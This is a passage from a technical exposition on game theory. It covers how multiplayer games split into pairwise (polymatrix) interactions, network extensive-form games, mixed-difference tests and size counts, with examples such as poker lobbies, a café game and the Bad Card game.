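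In this count, each person has their own set of groups, which is slightly more general than a hypergraphical game. Ortiz and Irfan (2016), in *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations*, define a format of this type and give an example with five players:

| Player | Groups that determine the player's payoff |
|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2} |
| 2 | {2, 5} |
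| 3 | {3, 5} |
| 4 | {1, 4} and {4, 5} |
| 5 | {1, 5} and {2, 3, 5} |

Player 2's action affects player 1's payoff, but player 1's action does not affect player 2's. The group {2, 3, 5} rules out a polymatrix description, because player 5's payoff may depend on the actions of players 2 and 3 jointly. A graphical game would merge player 5's two groups into one table for players 1, 2, 3 and 5, and player 4's two groups into one table for players 1, 4 and 5. With two actions per player, the separate groups need 32 numbers, the graphical game 36 and the full table 160. With ten actions per player, the sizes are 1,600, 11,300 and 500,000.

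A description can be shorter still if many groups have the same payoff function. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (2010) uses *coloured* hypergraphical games, where the colour of a group determines its function. In the ladder game where each household has three neighbours, all 20 households could share a single table of 16 numbers.

Some simple games cannot be broken down into interactions among small groups. When 20 players play the passing game simultaneously, everybody still receives 1 only if all of them pass. No sum over groups of fewer than 20 players gives these payoffs, so the hypergraphical format needs the full payoff table. Rubinstein uses the term *succinct games* for a wider class that includes the passing game. The description of a succinct game is a circuit, a network of simple logical operations that computes any entry of the payoff table. For the passing game, the circuit only has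 to check whether all 20 players pass.

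## Sequential games played along the edges of a network

Payoff tables are an inefficient way to represent two-player games with several moves, so Piliouras and colleagues put a game tree on each edge of the network instead, creating a *network extensive-form game*.

### How the game works

The construction starts from a graph whose nodes are the players. Each edge has a game tree for the two players it joins. These *edge games* all have perfect recall and may include chance moves. In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, MacQueen and Wright (2023) call the two-player game on an edge a "subgame", a word that more often means a part of a game tree.

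Each player has a single *behavioural plan*, which gives the probability of every action at every one of the player's information sets. An information set may contain positions from several edge games, and the player must act in the same way at all of them, even though the opponents differ. The payoff of player *u* is the sum over all neighbours *v*,

*U*ᵤ(*σ*) = Σᵥ *p*ᵤᵥ(*σ*ᵤ, *σ*ᵥ),

where *σ*ᵤ is the plan of player *u*, and *p*ᵤᵥ is the expected payoff of *u* in the game with *v*.

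Piliouras and colleagues illustrate this with an online poker lobby, where an edge joins two users if they play two-player poker against each other. Suppose Ann plays Kuhn poker against Bob and, in a separate match, against Cal. She moves first and holds a Queen in both. If both situations belong to the same information set, she must bet with the same probability against Bob as against Cal. If she can see who her opponent is, she has two information sets and can bet more often against Bob than against Cal. When all players can tell all their matches apart, the lobby is a collection of unrelated two-player games. The number of leaves is the same whether or not players can tell their matches apart.

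The stakes can differ between matches, which changes the payoffs but not the shape of the trees. In the *zero-sum* games that Piliouras and colleagues study, all players' payoffs add up to zero for every combination of plans, although a single edge game need not be zero-sum. (Their formal definition sets each player's own payoff to zero, presumably by mistake, since their proofs use the sum.) The zero-sum condition matters for the convergence of their learning rule but does not affect how the description grows.

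### Perfect recall across edge games

Perfect recall in each edge game does not guarantee that a player remembers everything relevant across the network. Suppose Ann offers one coffee machine to Bob and another to Cal. She names a single price to Bob, but she can name a second price to Cal if Cal refuses the first.

```
With Bob:  Ann* ─┬─ high ── Bob accepts or refuses
                 └─ low  ── Bob accepts or refuses

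With Cal:  Ann ─┬─ high ── Cal ─┬─ accept
                │               └─ refuse ── Ann* ─┬─ high ── Cal accepts or refuses
                │                                  └─ low  ── Cal accepts or refuses
                └─ low (sold at once)
```

The stars mark two positions in the same information set. Each tree has perfect recall on its own, because each contains only one of these positions. But at a starred position Ann does not know whether she has already named a price, so in the game with Cal she has forgotten her first move.

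Piliouras and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring *consistency*. If two of a player's positions belong to the same information set, the player must have passed through the same earlier information sets and taken the same actions there to reach both, even if the positions are in different edge games. Ann's game violates this because she has already moved before reaching one starred position but not the other. It would also be inconsistent if she had named one earlier price in each game, but a high one to Bob and a low one to Cal.

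Because of the violation, the sequence form can place contradictory constraints on the same weights. If Ann opens with a high price to Cal with probability 0.6, the weights of her two continuations at the starred position must add up to 0.6. In the game with Bob, where she has made no earlier move, the weights at the same information set must add up to 1. Giving Ann separate information sets for the two starred positions removes the contradiction.

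The poker lobby is consistent because positions in the same information set share the same seat, card and betting so far, and therefore the same earlier actions by the player.

### Payoffs in sequence form

In a consistent game, one list of weights *x*ᵤ describes the behaviour of player *u* in all edge games. For each neighbour *v* there is a matrix *A*ᵘᵛ with a row for each sequence of *u* and a column for each sequence of *v*. If a pair of sequences leads to a leaf, the entry is the payoff of *u* at that leaf times the probability of the chance moves on the way. If the pair leads to several leaves, the entry is the sum of these products, and if it leads to none, the entry is zero. The expected payoff is then

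*U*ᵤ = *x*ᵤᵀ · Σᵥ *A*ᵘᵛ · *x*ᵥ.

The sum over *v* gives the total value of each of *u*'s sequences against all neighbours. Multiplying by *x*ᵤᵀ weights these values by how often *u* plays each sequence and adds them up. Piliouras and colleagues index the rows and columns by positions and leaves instead of sequences, but the formula is otherwise the same.

For example, the player from the earlier section who holds a Queen gives weight 0.4 to "check, then call". If the opponent holds a King and always bets with it after a check, the first player loses two chips by calling. This deal has probability 1/6, so the leaf adds 1/6 × 0.4 × 1 × (−2) ≈ −0.13 to the first player's expected payoff. The matrix for one match has 13 × 13 = 169 entries, of which only 30 correspond to leaves. A player who moves first in some matches and second in others has 12 information sets and therefore 25 weights, but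 only 13 are used in any one match.

Each term in the formula contains two weights, one for each player in the match. If six players moved on the same path, each term would contain six. Garg, Jiang and Mehta (2011), in *Bilinear Games*, show that one-shot polymatrix games and two-player game trees share this form, in which payoffs are products of two lists of weights and a matrix. The two kinds of game differ in the equations the weights must satisfy. In a one-shot polymatrix game, each player's weights are probabilities that add up to 1, while a game tree has an equation for every information set. Schwarz and colleagues note that the set of valid weights for a tree is commonly called a *treeplex*.

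### The size of a poker lobby

The size of the whole game is the sum of the sizes of the edge trees, because adding an edge game does not multiply the number of leaves in the others. Each leaf has two payoffs, one for each player in that edge game.

If every pair of players in the lobby plays one match of Kuhn poker, *n* players have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 matches with 30 leaves each:

| Players | Matches | Leaves | Payoffs |
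|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 30 | 60 |
| 6 | 15 | 450 | 900 |
| 20 | 190 | 5,700 | 11,400 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 148,500 | 297,000 |

With six players, the pairwise games have 450 leaves in total, compared with 972,720 when all six share one pot. A sparser network has even fewer leaves. In their simulation, Piliouras and colleagues had five players each play exactly two matches, which makes five matches and 150 leaves.

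Replacing the trees with tables of complete strategies would undo much of the reduction in size. Each match would need 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells with two payoffs each, so the 15 matches would need 122,880 payoffs instead of 900.

### One ordinary tree for the whole network

A network game also fits into a single ordinary game tree of about the same size. The tree begins with a chance move that picks one edge, each with the same probability. The two players on that edge play their edge game, and nobody else moves. At the end, these two receive their usual payoffs multiplied by the number of edges, and everyone else receives 0. With three players and three matches, the tree looks like this:

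```
Chance ─┬─ 1/3 ── match of Ann and Bob    payoffs × 3, Cal gets 0
        ├─ 1/3 ── match of Ann and Cal    payoffs × 3, Bob gets 0
        └─ 1/3 ── match of Bob and Cal    payoffs × 3, Ann gets 0
```

The information sets are the same as in the network game, so players learn nothing about the chance move beyond what they could already distinguish there. For example, if Ann could not tell Bob from Cal in the lobby, she cannot tell which of them chance has picked.

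With |*E*| edges, each edge game has probability 1/|*E*| and payoffs |*E*| times as large. The two factors cancel, so every combination of plans gives each player the same expected payoff as in the network game, and the Nash equilibria are the same. Individual results vary more, but this makes no difference to a player who maximises expected payoff. In the six-player lobby, Ann plays five matches and can lose at most ten chips in total. In the combined tree, she sits out two times in three but can lose 30 chips when she plays.

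Positions from different edge games are now positions in one tree. Consistency requires that positions in the same information set share the player's own history, which is the definition of perfect recall.

The combined tree for the lobby has the same 450 leaves. If a single chance move deals both cards in each match, the 15 separate trees have 825 positions in total, and the combined tree has 826 because it adds a chance move at the start. An ordinary tree lists six payoffs at each leaf, or 2,700 in all, but 1,800 of them are zeros for players outside the match.

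Putting all 15 matches on the same path instead, one after another, would produce 30¹⁵ or about 1.4 × 10²² leaves, because every leaf of one match would continue with a full copy of the next. This tree would also violate perfect recall, because a player who must use the same plan in every match could return to the same information set several times on one path without remembering the earlier visits.

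The same technique shortens the trees of one-shot games. With 20 players and two actions each, a tree in which everybody moves has 1,048,576 leaves. If the game is polymatrix, a tree that starts with a choice among the 190 pairs has only 190 × 4 = 760 leaves. With two payoffs at each leaf, that makes 1,520 numbers, as many as in the polymatrix format. Pairwise games with small edge games therefore have short descriptions even as ordinary trees, as long as not every player has to move on every path.

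Trees of this kind belong to a wider class of games in which chance determines who takes part and the players may not know who the others are. Milchtaich develops definitions of equilibrium for these games in *Random-Player Games*.

### Trees with at most two players on each path

In the combined tree, at most two players move on any path. Conversely, any tree with this property represents a pairwise game, up to strategic equivalence. Two games are *strategically equivalent* if each player's payoffs differ only by terms that the player's own action cannot change.

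The proof uses the earlier formula for a player's expected payoff, a sum with one term per leaf. Each term contains one weight for each player who moves on the path to that leaf. For a player *u*, there are three cases:

- If *u* and one other player *v* move on the path, the term contains only the weights of *u* and *v*, so it belongs to the edge game between them.
- If *u* is the only player who moves, the term depends only on the plan of *u*, and any one of *u*'s edge games can include it.
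- If *u* does not move, the term does not contain a weight of *u*. Since *u* cannot change it, strategic equivalence allows one to drop it.

The remaining terms sum to *x*ᵤᵀ · Σᵥ *A*ᵘᵛ · *x*ᵥ. Each leaf contributes at most two payoffs, one for each player who moves on its path, so the pairwise description has no more payoffs than the original tree.

Suppose Ann offers a contract to either Bob or Cal, and the person she chooses accepts or refuses. The tree has three players and four leaves, but only two players move on each path. In the edge game between Ann and Bob, choosing Cal ends the game with a payoff of 0 for both players. Choosing Bob does the same in the edge game between Ann and Cal.

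Suppose Bob also earns something if Ann and Cal sign a contract. This payoff depends jointly on Ann's choice and Cal's answer, so no sum of games between Bob and one other player can reproduce it. But Bob never moves on that path and cannot influence the payoff, so leaving it out does not change which plan is best for him, whatever the others do. The omission can change other properties of the game, such as whether the players' payoffs add up to zero.

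The condition applies to a particular tree, and the same game can have several trees. The polymatrix game with 20 players has one tree in which everyone moves on every path and another in which only two players move on any path. A tree with three or more players on some path may therefore still represent a pairwise game, depending on its payoffs.

### Types as players

A special case of this link appeared almost fifty years before the work on network extensive-form games. In a two-player *Bayesian game*, chance assigns each player a *type*, such as how much they value an item at an auction. Each player learns only their own type, and then each chooses one action. Howson and Rosenthal (1974), in *Bayesian Equilibria of Finite Two-Person Games with Incomplete Information*, proved that the equilibria of such games are equivalent to the Nash equilibria of certain polymatrix games with more players.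 They used a "Selten model", which treats every type as a separate player. Each path through the game tree then consists of a chance draw, a move by one type of the first player and a move by one type of the second.

In *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games*, Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2014) describe how to convert a two-player Bayesian game into a polymatrix game of the same size. An edge joins every type of the first player to every type of the second, and no edge joins two types of the same player. The payoffs on an edge are those of the original game for that pair of types, multiplied by the probability of the opponent's type given one's own.

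If two bidders each have ten types and three possible bids, there are 100 pairs of types. Each pair has nine combinations of bids, each with two payoffs, so the Bayesian game has 1,800 payoffs. The polymatrix game, with 20 players and 100 edges, also has 1,800. Garg and colleagues point out that the normal form of a two-player Bayesian game grows exponentially with the number of types. In this example each bidder has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 strategies, so the normal form has almost 3.5 billion cells.

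Garg and colleagues multiply the payoffs by the probability of the pair of types instead of the conditional probability. For a given type, the two versions differ by a constant factor, so the best bid is the same in both. If a bidder has a certain type with probability 0.2, for example, that type's payoffs are five times as large in the conditional version.

The same idea works for some sequential games. In two-player Kuhn poker, one can treat each card in each seat as a separate player, which gives six players with two information sets each. Every deal is an edge between a card in the first seat and a different card in the second, and the six edges form a ring. Each edge game has five leaves, so the total is again 30 leaves. The equilibria stay the same because a player's decisions with a Jack have no effect on that player's payoff with a Queen.

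*Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* extends the construction for Bayesian games to more than two original players if their payoffs are sums over pairs. The types may be correlated, and a pair's payoffs may depend on the types of other players. In that case, the edge between two types uses an average over the types of all other players. The construction remains practical only if one can compute these averages efficiently.

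### When all players share a changing situation

Play in one edge game of a network does not affect the course of another. Many sequential games lack this separation because all players' actions change a common situation. *Markov games* are a standard model of such games. In each round, the game is in one of several *states*, all players choose an action, and each receives a payoff. The probability of each possible next state can depend on the current state and on all the actions.

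Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, warn that pairwise structure in such games may be "fragile". They require the sum of the current payoff and the expected future value to split into parts that each involve one pair of players, whatever values the future states have. Splitting only the payoffs of each round this way is not enough, because players also care about the value of the next state.

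They prove that, with more than two players, this is the case exactly when each round's payoffs split into payoffs between pairs of players and the next state depends on the actions in a particular way, which *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) describes as a random draw. Chance first picks one player as the *controller*, with probabilities that may depend on the state, and only the controller's action then influences the next state. Since the next state can matter to everyone, only players who are neighbours of all the others can be controllers. If no player is, nobody's actions can influence the next state.

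Suppose the weekly payoffs of the three café owners split into pairwise terms, and their square can become popular, raising next week's takings. If it becomes popular only when all three cafés are open, the future value depends on all three choices jointly, and the pairwise structure is lost. But suppose a newspaper visits one café at random each week, and the square becomes popular if that café is open. Each open café then adds one third to the probability that the square becomes popular, so the pairwise structure survives because the effects of the owners' choices add up.

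The controller condition also reduces the number of transition probabilities. With ten players, two actions each and five states, a general Markov game has 5 × 2¹⁰ × 5 = 25,600 of them. If all ten players can be controllers, 10 × 5 × 2 × 5 = 500 are enough, plus 50 for the choice of controller.

### When the edge games are large

If no edge tree has more than *T* leaves, a network with *n* players has at most *T* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2 leaves in total. For a fixed *T*, this bound is polynomial in *n*. Piliouras and colleagues say that the description scales polynomially with the number of agents, which is correct if *T* is fixed, but they do not state this condition.

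The description can still grow exponentially if the pairwise games grow with the number of players. In a league of *n* players where every pair plays a match of *n* moves, with two choices at each move, each match has 2ⁿ leaves. A league of 20 has 190 × 2²⁰, or about 199 million leaves, and a league of 21 has about 440 million. The game splits perfectly into pairs, but if the payoffs have no pattern, the counting argument from the earlier section applies to every match, and no other format will be much shorter.

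Edge games can grow with the number of players, as long as they grow slowly. Suppose each match of Kuhn poker in the lobby still has only two players but uses a deck of *n* + 1 cards, as in the version with one pot. Each match then has 5 · *n*(*n* + 1) leaves. With six players, there are 210 leaves per match and 3,150 in total, and the total grows roughly with the fourth power of *n*.

A fixed edge game can also be too large on its own. Piliouras and colleagues put the number of parameters in Texas Hold'em at about 10¹⁸, which they call prohibitive even for two players. Connecting six players in all possible pairs multiplies this by only 15. Leduc poker is much smaller, with a sequence form of dimension 337, but even it became difficult to simulate in their experiments once several players took part in several matches.

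## Testing whether a game splits into pairwise games

A game written as a table or a tree may be a polymatrix game without looking like one. It is polymatrix exactly when the effect of one opponent's choice on a player's payoff never depends on another opponent's choice.

### The mixed-difference test

Fix a player's own action, choose two opponents and hold everyone else's action constant. Suppose the first opponent can switch from *b* to *b*′ and the second from *c* to *c*′. The *mixed difference* is

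*u*(*b*′, *c*′) − *u*(*b*′, *c*) − *u*(*b*, *c*′) + *u*(*b*, *c*),

where *u* is the player's payoff. This is the change in payoff when both opponents switch, minus the changes when each switches alone. In the original café game, suppose Ann opens while Bob and Cal switch from shut to open. The mixed difference is −1 − 2 − 2 + 6 = 1. Bob's opening costs Ann 4 if Cal is shut but only 3 if Cal is open, and the mixed difference measures this gap.

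A player's payoff is a sum of two-player payoffs if and only if every mixed difference is zero. This must hold for each of the player's own actions, each pair of opponents, each way those two opponents can both switch actions, and each combination of the remaining players' actions.

If a player's payoff is a sum of two-player payoffs, each term depends on only one opponent's action. So when two opponents switch actions, the total change is the sum of the two separate changes, and the mixed difference is zero.

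For the other direction, suppose all mixed differences are zero and choose a reference action for each opponent, such as "shut". Start with all opponents at their reference actions and switch them one at a time to the actions they actually take. Since the mixed differences are zero, each switch changes the payoff by the same amount whether or not other opponents have already switched. Every change can therefore be measured from the reference point:

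*u*ᵢ(*a*) = *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *r*) + Σⱼ [*u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ, *r*) − *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *r*)].

Here *r* means that all opponents not listed take their reference actions. Each bracket contains the player's own action and one opponent's action, so it belongs to the game with that opponent. The first term contains only the player's own action and can be divided equally among the *n* − 1 games.

The proof also shows how to construct the two-player tables. In the version of the café game that splits, dividing a lone owner's payoff of 6 equally between their two pairwise games gives the entry 3 in the earlier table, and subtracting 4 for a competitor gives the entry −1.

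Proving that a game splits into pairwise games requires checking the whole payoff table, though four payoffs can be enough to prove that it does not. If a game with ten players and two actions each does split, 20 of a player's payoffs determine the other 1,004.

### Ignoring what a player cannot change

For many purposes, a game only needs to be strategically equivalent to a polymatrix game. The mixed differences can then be nonzero, as long as each one is the same for all of the player's own actions.

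To see why, suppose a payoff is a sum over pairs plus a term that the player's own action cannot change. The sum adds nothing to the mixed differences, and the extra term adds the same amount for every action of the player. Conversely, suppose the mixed differences don't depend on the player's own action. Pick one of the player's actions, such as "shut", and subtract from each of the player's payoffs what "shut" would have earned against the same actions by the opponents. The player cannot change the subtracted amount, so the new game is strategically equivalent to the old one. Each new mixed difference is the old one minus its value at "shut". These are equal, so the new mixed differences are all zero and the new payoff splits into pairs.

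In the contract game from the previous section, Ann offers a contract to Bob or Cal. Suppose Bob earns an extra 4 if Ann and Cal sign. If Ann switches from choosing Bob to choosing Cal, and Cal switches from refusing to accepting, the mixed difference in Bob's payoff is 4 whether he plans to accept or refuse.

| Game | Mixed difference for each own action | Splits into pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Café game with −2 when all three open | open: 0, shut: 0 | yes, exactly |
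| Contract game, Bob's payoff | accept: 4, refuse: 4 | up to strategic equivalence |
| Original café game | open: 1, shut: 0 | no |
| Ladder game, household with two neighbours | buy: 0, don't buy: −1 | no |

In the passing game with three or more players, suppose all of a player's opponents pass, and then two of them switch to "stop". The mixed difference in the player's payoff is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 if the player passes and 0 if the player stops, so the game does not split into pairwise games, even up to strategic equivalence.

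This holds whether the players move in turn or at the same time, because both versions have the same strategy table.

Strategic equivalence preserves the Nash equilibria but can discard information about who gains. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, give a three-player example in which the third player makes no choices. The first player can switch to an action that leaves their own payoff at 0 but moves one unit from the second player to the third. Because the third player makes no choices, a strategically equivalent game could pay that player 0 throughout. This would hide the transfer, which matters to Li and Huang because they study how one player's new strategy can shift value between the others.

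### How rare splitting is

One player's payoffs in a one-shot game are a list of *m*ⁿ numbers, or a point in a space with *m*ⁿ dimensions. The payoffs that split into pairs fill a much smaller subspace. For each of the *m* own actions, one can freely choose the payoff at the reference point and the effect of each opponent's *m* − 1 other actions. The number of dimensions is therefore

*m*(1 + (*n* − 1)(*m* − 1)).

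With two actions per player, this is 2*n*:

| Players | Dimensions of one player's payoffs | Dimensions that split into pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 |

For ten players, the pairwise tables contain 360 numbers but represent only 200 dimensions of payoffs, because different ways of splitting payoffs among the tables can give the same totals. With three players, the pairwise tables save no space, since they and the full table both have 24 numbers, and they can represent only 18 of the full table's 24 dimensions.

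Splitting is no less rare when we allow for strategic equivalence and consider only the payoffs that affect a player's decisions. With ten players and two actions each, only 512 of the 1,024 dimensions of a player's payoffs affect that player's choice, and pairwise payoffs span 10 of those 512.

MacQueen (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability*, notes that most games do not split into pairwise games, meaning they are not polymatrix games. If the payoffs are random real numbers, a game with three or more players splits with probability zero. If every payoff is 0 or 1 and each player has two actions, a player's payoff splits only if, for each of that player's actions, at most one opponent affects it. For a given action, 6 of the 16 possible payoff patterns satisfy this with two opponents, and 8 of the 256 do with three. About one in 360 three-player games of this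 kind splits exactly, compared with about one in 1.1 trillion four-player games.

### The smallest set of interactions

A game that fails the test may still split into interactions among three or four players. To find out, one first has to remove the parts of the payoffs that don't affect anyone's decisions.

Arditti, Como and Fagnani (2020), in *Graphical Games and Decomposition*, do this by subtracting from each payoff its average over the player's own actions, with the opponents' actions held fixed. They then link the player to every opponent who still affects the result. They prove that this gives the smallest graph that any strategically equivalent game can have. In the contract game, the subtraction removes Bob's bonus and therefore his link to Cal.

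A graph shows which players affect each player's payoff, but not whether their effects are additive. In *Separable Games*, Arditti and colleagues therefore use a *hypergraph*, which links each player to groups of opponents. The player's payoff is a sum with one term per group, like the sums over small groups described earlier. It may also include a term that depends on all the opponents' actions but not on the player's own.

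They prove that every game has exactly one smallest hypergraph of this kind. Each group in the smallest hypergraph is contained in some group of every other hypergraph that describes the game.

The main step in the proof is that two different ways of splitting a payoff can be combined into a finer one. Suppose a fourth owner, Dan, joins the café game, and Ann's payoff from opening can be written in two ways:

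*f*(Bob, Cal) + *g*(Dan) = *h*(Bob) + *k*(Cal, Dan).

Moving *g* to the other side gives

*f*(Bob, Cal) = *h*(Bob) + *k*(Cal, Dan) − *g*(Dan).

The left side does not depend on Dan, so the right side cannot either, and we can replace Dan's action there with "shut". This makes *f* the sum of a function of Bob's action and a function of Cal's. Ann's payoff therefore splits into separate effects of Bob, Cal and Dan, which are the overlaps between the original groups.

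With more groups, some terms on larger overlaps may remain after one step. Arditti and colleagues show that repeating the step removes them. To allow for strategic equivalence, they add one group that contains all of a player's opponents but not the player, and assign to it the part of the player's payoff that the player cannot change.

Mixed differences over more than two opponents identify the groups. The mixed difference over three opponents is the change in the mixed difference over two of them when the third switches actions. A group belongs to the smallest hypergraph if a mixed difference over all its members depends on the player's own action and no larger group containing it has this property.

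In the passing game with 20 players, the difference over all 19 opponents combines 2¹⁹ payoffs. If a player passes, only one of these payoffs is nonzero, so the difference is 1 or −1. If a player stops, the difference is 0. Each player therefore has a single group containing all 19 opponents, which proves the earlier claim that no sum over smaller groups can reproduce the game.

Linking each player to everyone in their groups in the smallest hypergraph gives the smallest graph, but the graph does not determine the hypergraph. In an example from *Graphical Games and Decomposition*, eight people decide whether to buy something. Seven gain one point for every neighbour who makes the same choice, while the eighth can borrow from any neighbour who buys, as in the ladder game. The graph shows only who each player's neighbours are, whereas the hypergraph gives each of the seven imitators a separate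 link to each neighbour and the eighth player one link to all neighbours together. A game splits into pairwise games up to strategic equivalence exactly when every group in its smallest hypergraph has one member.

Ortiz found that potential games on trees and grids always split in this way, and hypergraphs also explain why. Groups in a potential game are symmetric, so if Bob and Cal jointly affect Ann's decision, then Ann and Cal jointly affect Bob's. Bob and Cal must therefore be neighbours. On a tree or grid, no two neighbours of the same player are neighbours of each other, so no group can have more than one member. Ortiz derived the result from a theorem about probability distributions, while Arditti and colleagues proved it directly.

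### A card game that does not split

In a sequential game, a player's choice is a complete strategy, so the test applies to the strategy table. A few leaves of the tree can still be enough to show that the game does not split.

MacQueen and Wright illustrate this with a four-player game called Bad Card. A dealer gives a bad card to one of players 0, 1 and 2, and good cards to the other two. The player with the bad card either calls or folds, and folding ends the game with no gains or losses. After a call, each of the other two either folds or calls. If both fold, the player with the bad card wins. Otherwise, the players with good cards who called win the pot. The dealer always receives 0.

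Suppose player 0 has the bad card and calls. Player 0 then wins *β* if both opponents fold and loses *β* if at least one of them calls. If this payoff were a sum over pairs, it would consist of an amount *D* from the game with the dealer, *C*₁ or *F*₁ from the game with player 1, and *C*₂ or *F*₂ from the game with player 2, where *C* stands for calling and *F* for folding. These amounts would have to satisfy four equations:

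| Player 1 | Player 2 | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| call | call | *D* + *C*₁ + *C*₂ = −*β* |
| call | fold | *D* + *C*₁ + *F*₂ = −*β* |
| fold | call | *D* + *F*₁ + *C*₂ = −*β* |
| fold | fold | *D* + *F*₁ + *F*₂ = *β* |

The left sides of the first and last equations have the same sum as the left sides of the middle two. But the right sides add up to 0 for one pair and −2*β* for the other, so the equations have no solution. The mixed difference is the gap between these sums, 2*β*. (A diagram in MacQueen's thesis has −*β*/2 at one of these leaves, which would make the mixed difference 3*β*/2.) If player 0 folds instead, the mixed difference is 0, so the game does not split even up to strategic equivalence.

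The joint effect of players 1 and 2 disappears once players stop making obviously bad moves. After the holder of the bad card has called, a player with a good card loses money by folding and wins money by calling, whatever the other player does. Folding is therefore *dominated*, meaning that another action is always better. Without these folds, player 0 always loses *β* by calling with the bad card.

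The remaining game is only strategically equivalent to a polymatrix game, and not to a constant-sum one, in which all players' payoffs always add up to the same constant. MacQueen and Wright incorrectly say that it is a constant-sum polymatrix game. Player 0 still wins *β*/2 if the dealer gives player 1 the bad card and player 1 calls, so the mixed difference over the dealer and player 1 is *β*/2, whatever player 0 does.

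Strategic equivalence lets us drop these winnings, but not the *β* that player 0 loses by calling with the bad card. This loss depends jointly on the choices of the dealer and player 0, so in a polymatrix game only the dealer's payoff could offset it. The dealer would then care who gets the bad card, but in Bad Card the dealer always receives 0.

To make the game split exactly, one must also remove calls with the bad card. These are now dominated too, because the other players never fold. All payoffs in the remaining game are 0, so it is also constant-sum.

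A game can fail the test because of moves that competent players would never make. MacQueen and Wright use this fact in their work on learning algorithms, since many of these algorithms stop playing dominated strategies.

### When observation links the players

The payoffs at the leaves of a tree can look pairwise even though the game does not split. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal paint their café signs in that order, each choosing red or blue after seeing the earlier signs. Cal pays Ann 1 if their colours match, and there are no other payments. At every leaf, Ann's payoff depends only on her own colour and Cal's.

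But Cal's strategy is a rule for responding to both earlier signs. Suppose Ann chooses red. Bob switches from always choosing red to always choosing blue, and Cal switches from always choosing red to copying Bob. Ann's payoffs are:

| | Cal always chooses red | Cal copies Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob always chooses red | 1 | 1 |
| Bob always chooses blue | 1 | 0 |

The mixed difference is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. If Ann chooses blue instead, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Because the mixed difference depends on Ann's own action, the game does not split even up to strategic equivalence. Bob's colour never appears in Ann's payoff, but it can influence Cal's colour in a way that depends on Cal's strategy.

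If Cal saw only Ann's sign, or neither sign, the game would split, because Ann's payoff would depend only on her strategy and Cal's. It doesn't split if Cal can see Bob's sign. The players' observations must therefore split into pairs, as well as their payoffs. In a Markov game, the players' effects on the next state must similarly split.

For the same reason, one cannot test a tree leaf by leaf. MacQueen and Wright propose a linear program for trees in which players see all earlier moves. It chooses pairwise payoffs separately at each leaf, but it finds a perfect split for every constant-sum tree, including the game with the signs.

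A player's expected payoff is linear in each player's sequence weights, so it is enough to test combinations of a limited number of independent strategies per player. Testing every combination of complete strategies would be impractical for most trees. In three-player Kuhn poker, each player has 33 weights that must satisfy 17 equations, one for the empty sequence and one for each of the 16 information sets. This leaves 16 free weights, so 17 independent strategies per player are enough. The test then needs 17³ = 4,913 combinations instead of all 281 trillion combinations of complete strategies. The number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of players.

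### Edge games that keep the whole tree

Even when a sequential game splits, it may not be obvious how to draw the two-player game trees, because other players' moves can come between those of the pair. MacQueen and Wright deal with this by keeping the original tree in every edge game. In the edge game between Ann and Cal, for example, Bob's positions remain but become chance moves. They call a game built this way a *poly-EFG*, short for polymatrix extensive-form game.

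The other rules are those of a network extensive-form game. The leaves of an edge game can have any payoffs, regardless of those in the original tree. The probabilities that replace the other players' choices don't matter either, as long as none is zero. For example, if one version of an edge game reaches a leaf with chance probability 1/2 and another with 1/4, doubling the payoff at that leaf in the second version makes the expected payoffs equal.

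MacQueen and Wright point out that a poly-EFG is exponentially smaller than the equivalent polymatrix game over complete strategies. It is no smaller than the original tree, however, because it contains a copy of that tree for every pair. When the edge games are constant-sum, each copy needs only one payoff per leaf and one constant, since the second player's payoff follows from the first player's. For the trees of *n*-player Kuhn poker, the formats need these numbers:

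| Players | Original tree | Poly-EFG on the same tree | Pairwise tables of complete strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 936 | 939 | about 12.9 billion |
| 6 | 5,836,320 | 14,590,815 | about 10¹³⁶ |

These sizes depend only on the shape of the tree, so they apply whether or not the payoffs of Kuhn poker actually split.

A poly-EFG description can be far longer than necessary. When 20 friends each choose between two messaging apps, the game tree has 1,048,576 leaves. The poly-EFG contains 190 copies of this tree, one for each pair of friends, with two payoffs at every leaf, or about 398 million payoffs in total. The polymatrix format needs only 1,520. The poly-EFG is larger because each copy includes the choices of the 18 friends outside the pair, even though these are now chance moves that neither player observes.

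One can shorten each copy by merging leaves that have the same sequence of moves for each member of the pair. In the messaging game, this reduces each copy from 1,048,576 leaves to four and brings the total back to 1,520 numbers. If each player has at most *S* sequences, a list of *n*(*n* − 1) · *S*² numbers is enough to describe any game that splits into pairs. The description is therefore polynomial in *n* if *S* is.

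But *S* can grow exponentially with the number of players, so passing the test does not guarantee a short description. If both players see every move in the league from the previous section, merging leaves does not shorten its matches, because different leaves correspond to different sequences.

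## Games that are close to pairwise

A game can fail the mixed-difference test by a little or a lot. MacQueen and Wright measure the failure by the game's distance δ from the nearest constant-sum polymatrix game, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. This distance is the smallest δ for which some constant-sum polymatrix game gives every player a payoff within δ of the original game's, for every combination of strategies.

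For the original café game, the nearest constant-sum polymatrix game gives each owner these payoffs against each of the other two:

| Own choice | Other café opens | Other café stays shut |
|---|---|---|
| open | 0.5 | 2 |
| shut | −1 | 0.5 |

The two payoffs in every edge game add up to 1, so the total for all three owners is always 3. The sums compare with the original payoffs as follows:

| Cafés open | Open owner, original | Open owner, fitted | Shut owner, original | Shut owner, fitted |
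|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | – | – |

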